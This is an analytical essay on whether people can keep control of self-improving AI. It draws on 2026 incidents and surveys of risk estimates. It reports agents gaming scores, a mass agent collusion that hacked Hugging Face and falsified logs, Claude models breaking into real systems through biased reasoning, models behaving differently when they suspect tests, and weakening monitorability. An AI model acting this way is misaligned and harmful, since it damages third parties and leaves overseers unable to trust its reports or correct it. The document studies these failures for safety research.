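All the reasons for building self-improving AI depend on the assumption that its builders can keep control of it. This means that people can understand, correct and stop each generation of AI, including any that the previous one designed. To understand a system, they must know its goals well enough to notice when these differ from what they intended. To correct it, they must change its behaviour so that the fault doesn't return in another form. To stop it, they must be able to shut it down, or withhold the next training run, before it does serious damage.

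Self-improvement makes all of this harder for the reasons Toner and colleagues gave. People have less time to react and see less of how each model was made. If a new generation arrives every month instead of every year, staff have only days or weeks to study it before it starts work on the next. If an AI chose the training method, staff have to rely on its explanation or try to work out the reasons themselves.

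Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. Companies already use models to grade the answers from which new models learn. Suppose the grading model slightly overrates work that looks finished. Training then rewards the next model for making work look finished, and that model may grade its own successor even more loosely. A reviewer based on the same model might share the flaw and miss it.

### Twenty generations

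How dangerous this is depends on how often it happens. Suppose each generation has the same small chance, *p*, of losing the aims that people intended, and that aims once lost stay lost. The chance that the intended aims survive *n* generations is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table gives the result for twenty generations and for two cases in which *p* changes along the way. All the numbers are invented.

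| Chance that a generation loses the intended aims | Chance that the aims survive twenty generations |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 0.82 |
| 5% every time | 0.36 |
| 5% at first, halving each time | 0.90 |
| 1% at first, growing by a tenth each time | 0.56 |

A process that starts with a 5% failure rate can therefore end up safer than one that starts at 1%. If the rate halves with each generation, nearly all the risk falls in the first five generations, when people would presumably still be checking closely. If the rate grows, most of the risk falls in the last ten, when people would understand the systems least. Optimists about self-improvement expect each generation to be a better safety researcher than the last, making failures rarer, while pessimists expect each generation to be harder to check, so that failures stay as common or become more common.

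The table also assumes that nobody notices a failure. If overseers catch and repair a share *c* of failures before the faulty system designs its successor, the failure rate drops from *p* to *p* × (1 − *c*). If *p* is 5% in every generation, catching four out of five failures lowers the rate to 1% and raises the chance of surviving twenty generations from 0.36 to 0.82. Builders could therefore keep control of fairly unreliable systems if they caught most of the faults. Nobody has measured *p* or *c* for an AI that designs its own successor, but experiments and incidents in 2026 provided some evidence about both.

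### AI as a safety researcher

Some of the best evidence that failures could become rarer comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an April experiment in which copies of Claude worked largely by themselves on the alignment problem of how a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. People face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

The experimenters took a fairly strong model that had not yet learned to give good answers, and had a much weaker model teach it by example. At worst, the strong model would end up no better than its teacher. At best, it would do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of this gap that a method closes:

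(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result).

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the student could get at most 80%, a student that gets 70% has closed half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results in a forum, and closed 97%. The agents worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. Much of the agents' appeal is that a company can buy more agent hours far more easily than it can hire alignment researchers.

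The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method closed 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic says this was a single early attempt with a simple way of scoring. It also says the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, so their methods may not work on others.

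People had chosen the problem and written the scoring, which depended on knowing the correct answers. That is a serious limit, because people supervising an AI more capable than they are would often not have those answers. Some agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. The experimenters still understood what the agents were doing, so they were able to catch and disqualify such entries. Anthropic warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" whose results people can't check.

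Anthropic concludes in its full account of the experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for common faults such as deception and flattery. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and Claude's ideas beat those of experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can reduce faults people already know how to measure. Reducing those faults would lower *p*, but if a fault didn't appear in any test, the agents would have no score to improve.

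### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and then reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on contract to it from Redwood Research.

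OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal system they all shared. On 8 July one of them set up what became the main message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and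 the agents could have cheated successfully without going further.

The agents looked for more information about the scorer and thought they might find it at Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company and ran their own code on its servers. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began and found that more than 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

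The agents were also well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own results but give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed an interest in doing this, and about 7% succeeded in places. The falsifications they found were small trials, and wherever an agent gave a reason, it wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But people also use these records to find out what an AI has done, so a successful falsification would hide a fault from a safety team whatever the agent's reason.

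OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The activity fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not discover, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. So OpenAI did not stop the attack by detecting it. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, about two months before the behaviour caused outside damage.

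The investigation had several limits. OpenAI set the period, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved. Because they had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

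None of the agents was designing a successor, and as far as the investigators could tell, they were only trying to get a passing score. The 1,200 were also a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. But a company that automates its research will have to run large numbers of agents on shared systems and will judge much of their work by scores. It may also rely on some agents to report others, which looks less dependable if agents tend to help peers they recognise are doing wrong. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

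### Claude's break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, found among about 141,000 test runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth, and a search of 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. In each case Claude was looking for a flag in an exercise. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected.

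- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
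- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

These incidents were less serious than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent that kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as part of the simulation in its reasoning.

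By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks that Claude was reckless and showed "biased reasoning", meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic reached this view partly by re-running the models from midway through the incidents with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

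The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack, but it attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. The research model had stopped its attack, which encouraged Anthropic in July, but this may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Anthropic regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. The company took about two months to correct this reading, even though it had complete transcripts and nothing had been concealed. If a process produced a new generation every month, the model under investigation would have had one successor by then, and possibly two.

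In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also had an incident with Mythos 5, during a similar exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. The model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

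Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the investigators asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies, so it is probably not an accident of one company's training.

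Several of these incidents began with a task that the agent could not complete as intended. OpenAI's agents were given impossible exercises, and Anthropic's research model started looking elsewhere when it couldn't reach its fictional target. UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible test, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. It did no damage and set off a security alert. Test designers can remove impossible tasks once they find them, but researchers can't, because nobody knows in advance which research problems can be solved. An AI that responds to failure by looking for another way to get a good score would have many opportunities to do so while designing its successor.

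### Better results from models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models behaved better when Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in the simulation, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training, including more exercises aimed at alignment, explain the improvement, although it never found a single root cause of the fault.

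Optimists predict this sort of improvement, and it took only a few months. But 30% is still a high rate, and one improvement doesn't show that failures will keep falling with each generation. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Anthropic also knew by then what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

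Anthropic had not known this when it assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026. It judged the model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and better aligned than every earlier Claude model, though it reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic says its audits before release found no sign of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never given a model an exercise that seemed real in some ways but not in others and that could not be solved by permitted means. Good test results therefore show only that a model lacks the faults people thought to test for, and later incidents may reveal others.

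Test results are also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, but only 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but in only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 1.4% of the tests and 9.1% of the real tasks.

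The 96% figure doesn't show that this is happening. A model might suspect a test and behave as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic asks Claude to do. It might also be just as suspicious during real work, which would make the tests representative. In the July incidents, suspicion had the opposite effect, because Mythos 5 reasoned that the attack was harmless in a simulation. For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real.

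Testers therefore need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic partly measures this. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that by this measure awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far good test results would carry over to real work. By cheema's account, Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of tests affects its confidence in the model's safety.

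### Reading a model's reasoning and its workings

If tests before release are unreliable, a developer can still monitor the system while it works. Companies commonly have one AI review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, and block anything dangerous. This monitoring is meant to raise *c*, the share of failures that overseers catch in the twenty-generation example.

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the Claude incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but Anthropic had switched off such filters for the tests in which the incidents occurred. Anthropic also has monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These would have missed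 the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. As far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 was not trying to deceive anyone. If a monitor accepts a bad argument that is sincere, a dishonest model could mislead it even more easily.

This kind of monitoring also works only while models write down the reasoning that matters. In May 2026 UK AISI published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that draws on 25 expert interviews about how oversight might deteriorate. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, followed up by testing new models before release. They found that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model can therefore misbehave less often while its remaining misbehaviour becomes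 harder to catch. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, thinks both may be happening and that much depends on which effect is larger. If the failure rate fell from 5% to 2% but the share of failures that overseers caught fell from 80% to 40%, the rate of uncaught failures would rise from 1% to 1.2%.

Interpretability researchers want to read a model's aims directly from its internal workings, so that they do not have to rely on what it writes. Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate the Claude incidents and found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. That evidence helped Anthropic to doubt the model's account, but it would not have been enough to decide whether to let the model design its successor.

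In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic hopes that as people hand more work to AI, they will also build the systems needed to check it. Judging by the Claude investigation, interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough to check that work.

After the summer's incidents, companies moved quickly to isolate their tests from the internet and add monitoring. These steps address the immediate causes, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. Verma (2026) objects in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain behavior they can't detect. Isolation is also least suited to self-improvement. A company can isolate an agent during a hacking test, but an agent that designs the next model needs access to the code, data and computers that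 produce it.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

People may not be the only ones with a control problem. An AI that built a more capable successor would have to make sure that the successor shared its aims. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most systems able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reasons as follows:

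1. A more capable AI may develop aims that conflict with those of whoever built it, and this is as true of an AI builder as of a human one.
2. An AI is likely to recognise this danger before it knows how to prevent it, so it will hold off.
3. AI systems could agree among themselves not to build successors more easily than people can.
4. Self-improvement is therefore somewhat unlikely even once it becomes possible.

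Salib argues that even an AI that copies its own goal into its successor can end up with a rival. If an AI earns credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a copy with the same rule will compete with it for steel. Even if the two shared a single goal, the original might not care about it, because training often produces an aim that was only correlated with the intended one. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants but left them wanting food and sex. To pass on what it does care about, the AI would have to find that in its own network, a problem that human interpretability researchers have not solved.

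Salib's second step depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own aims. Salib works through all six orders, which fall into three groups:

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk comes first | Waits until it can both improve and align a successor | Low |
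| Improvement, then recognising the risk, then alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Alignment comes before recognising the risk | Improves as soon as it is able to, without a pause | High |

Salib thinks the safest case is the most likely because, of the three abilities, recognising the risk is the easiest and solving alignment is the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, and GPT-4 could already explain it in 2023. Far fewer people can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

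That last condition is the main weakness, because so far companies have decided whether to build the next model. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code because people ask it to. Salib's argument is about an AI that chooses whether to improve itself, so his conclusion would affect a company only if its AI refused the work or secretly did it badly, and in that case people would already have lost some control.

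The argument also holds only if the AI has lasting aims of its own that a successor could frustrate. The next model poses no threat to a system that aims only to finish its current task. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had narrow aims of this kind, and some of them gave up their own chance of success to help the others. An agent that treats other agents as peers might treat its successor as one too. Nobody has tested this, but it is at least as natural a reading of the incident as the idea that agents guard their own goals.

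Being able to explain a danger also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Clune and many people at Anthropic understand the argument as well as anyone, and they continue to build. Salib suggests that competition may explain this, and thinks AI systems could overcome competition by cooperating. The July incident gives some support to the idea that AI systems could cooperate, since hundreds of agents coordinated without anyone's permission. But systems that could agree to block their own improvement could also agree to do something worse.

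The pause would also end if an AI found a way to align successors with itself, because it could then continue building them while preserving its own aims, whatever they were. In the twenty-generation example, failures would become very rare from that point on. That would be good if the AI still had the aims that people intended, but if an earlier generation had lost them, every later one would preserve the wrong aims.

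## What researchers say in surveys, interviews and public statements

Nobody has measured how likely people are to lose control of an AI that designs its own successor, so every published probability of catastrophe is a judgement. The companies building such systems employ many of the people best placed to judge. These employees have seen unreleased models and internal results, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have jobs, shares and reputations at stake.

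### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously worked for one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team had invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and earlier participants' recommendations.

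Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field asked how AI would speed up research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what companies would do with such systems, how the risk compared with other risks from AI, and what might reduce it.

Twenty of the 25 participants placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other dangers from AI worse, and 17 worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six feared that whoever automated research first would gain a permanent lead. Field did not ask for a probability, so a participant could rank this risk above all others and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

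All but two of the 25 participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, and those two disliked the term. Sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Much of the doubt concerned research ideas, which participants often expected to be harder for AI than running experiments. Two thought, like Yang, that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

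The result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because only one in seven invitees took part, and many participants had already published on self-improvement or were part of the team's network. Field and colleagues deliberately included people with contrary views and make no claim about a consensus. Field devised the categories alone and used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, so another reader might have sorted them differently. The interviews took place before the measurements and break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some participants' minds.

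### Why company and university researchers disagree

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of present methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improvement and that their leaders encouraged it. Some academics described it as a risky subject for a career, and one said that a person who raised it might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

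*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations that participants gave for the split. One is that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Another is that company researchers have repeatedly seen their models beat expectations. The third is that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

Outsiders should move towards the insiders' view if experience inside the companies explains most of the difference, but not if recruitment and salesmanship explain it. Some evidence favours experience. Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration was closer to METR's later result than Greenblatt's forecast from outside was. But working at a company can also mislead people. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months from runaway self-improvement.

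### Red lines and transparency

Participants were also split on red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" is more closely related to the danger, but such improvement is very hard to measure. One company researcher thought checking whether everyone complied would be a nightmare. Another participant said that a limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.

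Almost all of the researchers favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research companies had automated. Many expected that outsiders would otherwise see less and less of the companies' work. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep the models most capable of research for internal use, because these would be worth more for doing research than as products. Four expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, enforcing red lines will require transparency too, because a government can't respond if it doesn't know that a company has crossed one.

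### The September 2026 paper

A year after the interviews, several builders signed a public warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Andrew Barto, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind present-day AI. Pachocki, Clune and Davidson also signed.

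They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They calculate that once AI can do the work of expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, the number that determines whether fully automated research would keep speeding itself up. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

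That condition is demanding. If experiments matter as much as researchers' labour, the threshold is 2, and even the highest of those estimates is lower. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They accept that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would delay progress. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence and deserves urgent preparation, but not that it is likely.

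They see three dangers in an explosion: society would have less time to adapt, people could lose oversight of AI research, and existing checks on power could fail. A state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, for instance, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. They want policymakers to consider:

- requiring standard reports on how far companies have automated their research and how fast their AI is improving
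- having outsiders evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or placing auditors inside companies
- limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular work in data centres
- drawing up emergency plans and strengthening defences, such as medical countermeasures against biological attack.

The paper doesn't ask for an immediate halt, and it warns that a government with the power to slow AI companies could abuse it by slowing all but a favoured one. But by signing it, Pachocki, Clark and Clune have asked governments to consider limits on work that they or their companies do. That is a step towards rules that bind everyone, though a much smaller one than if they accepted a limit before their rivals did.

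### Surveys of the chance of catastrophe

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 2023 survey, done before AI did much AI research. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers several times, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

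Individual answers varied widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the mean of the 1,321 answers was 16.2%, three times the median, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

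Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also found that the median among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI was also 5%.

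People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% as everyone else. That is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the result, but it is also a reason not to treat 5% as a considered forecast. The answers also barely changed with the time span. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 2023 mean as 14.4% for the next hundred years, close to the 16.2% for a question with no time limit. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates, but they do show that some people who work on AI take extinction seriously.

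How a survey recruits its respondents can affect the results far more than it seems to have done here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to almost the same question from people who attended an event at Harvard on the subject. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys. Close agreement is weak evidence when the answers come from the same sources, and this may also apply to colleagues who discuss AI risk with one another every week.

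Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In 2025 the panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median risk is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

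This comparison is more useful than a single probability to someone deciding whether to build, because builders help determine which scenario happens. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters said rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. But a developer considering a slower pace would need to know how much safer it would be to reach the same abilities ten years later, and the scenarios don't show this because they differ in how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it improves.

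Estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of them, the experts judged the chance of a catastrophe to be above 10%. These results sound far worse than the panel's forecast because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The panel also gave high odds for smaller disasters, with its median expert estimating a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion.

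### A resignation and its aftermath

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Thompson reports that he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build self-improving AI, because he feared such systems could escape control and destroy humanity. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he thought both companies were too focused on beating each other. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

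Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure over safety as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement of this kind at frontier developers since 2023. More unusually, colleagues who stayed agreed with him. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a public reply that backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios.

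Critics saw such warnings as marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Warning that a product is frightening may make it sound powerful, and rules written for it may favour large companies. But marketing does not easily explain why Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

### Comparing the numbers

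*The AI Risk Spectrum* collects probabilities of "doom" from below 0.01%, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by the word. People often list such figures together as if they measured the same thing, but those below cover widely different outcomes and time spans. The figures for Amodei and Hinton come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

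| Who | Probability | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid (median) | 5% | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity | By 2050 |
| Hinton, reported in 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
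| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |

Amodei's figure is the highest, but Hubinger's is arguably the most alarming, because Amodei's is for a future that goes really badly, which need not mean human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Amodei of 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". That could include a dictatorship or a war that people survive.

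Hubinger's estimate is also much higher than the panel's over the same length of time. If the risk were equal every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 5% by 2050 would be about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's yearly figure is at least five times the panel's, even though he means the death of everyone, while the panel means the death of one person in ten and assumes rapid progress. Differences in wording can't explain this gap, so Hubinger and the median expert disagree about the risk.

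Some people who build or oversee AI give conditions instead of probabilities. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could die as a result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face attack that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare for its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A condition can be more useful than a probability because it shows what would have to change. Christiano's condition would require OpenAI to make alignment more robust before going ahead, though the company would still need to decide how to tell whether it had succeeded.

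A particular builder cannot tell from any of these figures whether to go on. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers AI as a whole, including AI from Anthropic's rivals, and he gave no separate estimates of the risk if Anthropic continues and if it stops.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks a representative sample of frontier developers' staff how likely they think a catastrophe is. The nearest thing is an open letter from July 2026, whose signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories as of 28 July, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Field writes that the total later reached 1,224 and that Anthropic and OpenAI both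 endorsed the letter.

The letter shows that support for being able to slow down is common inside these companies, including among top leaders such as Amodei and Pachocki, who both signed. It can't show how large the signers think the risk is. It also can't show what share of staff are worried, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen it. Nearly a quarter of those on the July list signed anonymously, so statements under people's own names probably miss some of the concern.

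Public statements also depend on who stays at a company and who chooses to speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 researchers. Forty put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, forty at 10% and twenty at 50%, so the average is about 14%. If ten of the most worried resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the forty who put the risk at 1% see no reason to talk about it, the average among the remaining staff who do speak publicly is 18%. A journalist who relied on those public statements would overestimate the staff's concern, and a poll of current staff would miss the people who resigned because they were worried.

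Nobody knows which effect is larger. Marks's remark that senior staff worry more doesn't settle it, because they might have seen more evidence, or people who already took the technology very seriously might be more likely to join early and rise. Field proposes that a US government centre regularly interview researchers at the top companies and keep their answers anonymous, so that officials learn what the researchers themselves expect, separately from what their employers announce. The interviews would be more informative if interviewers included people who had recently left and asked each person to estimate the risk both with and without their own company in the race.

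## How well developers assess their own risks

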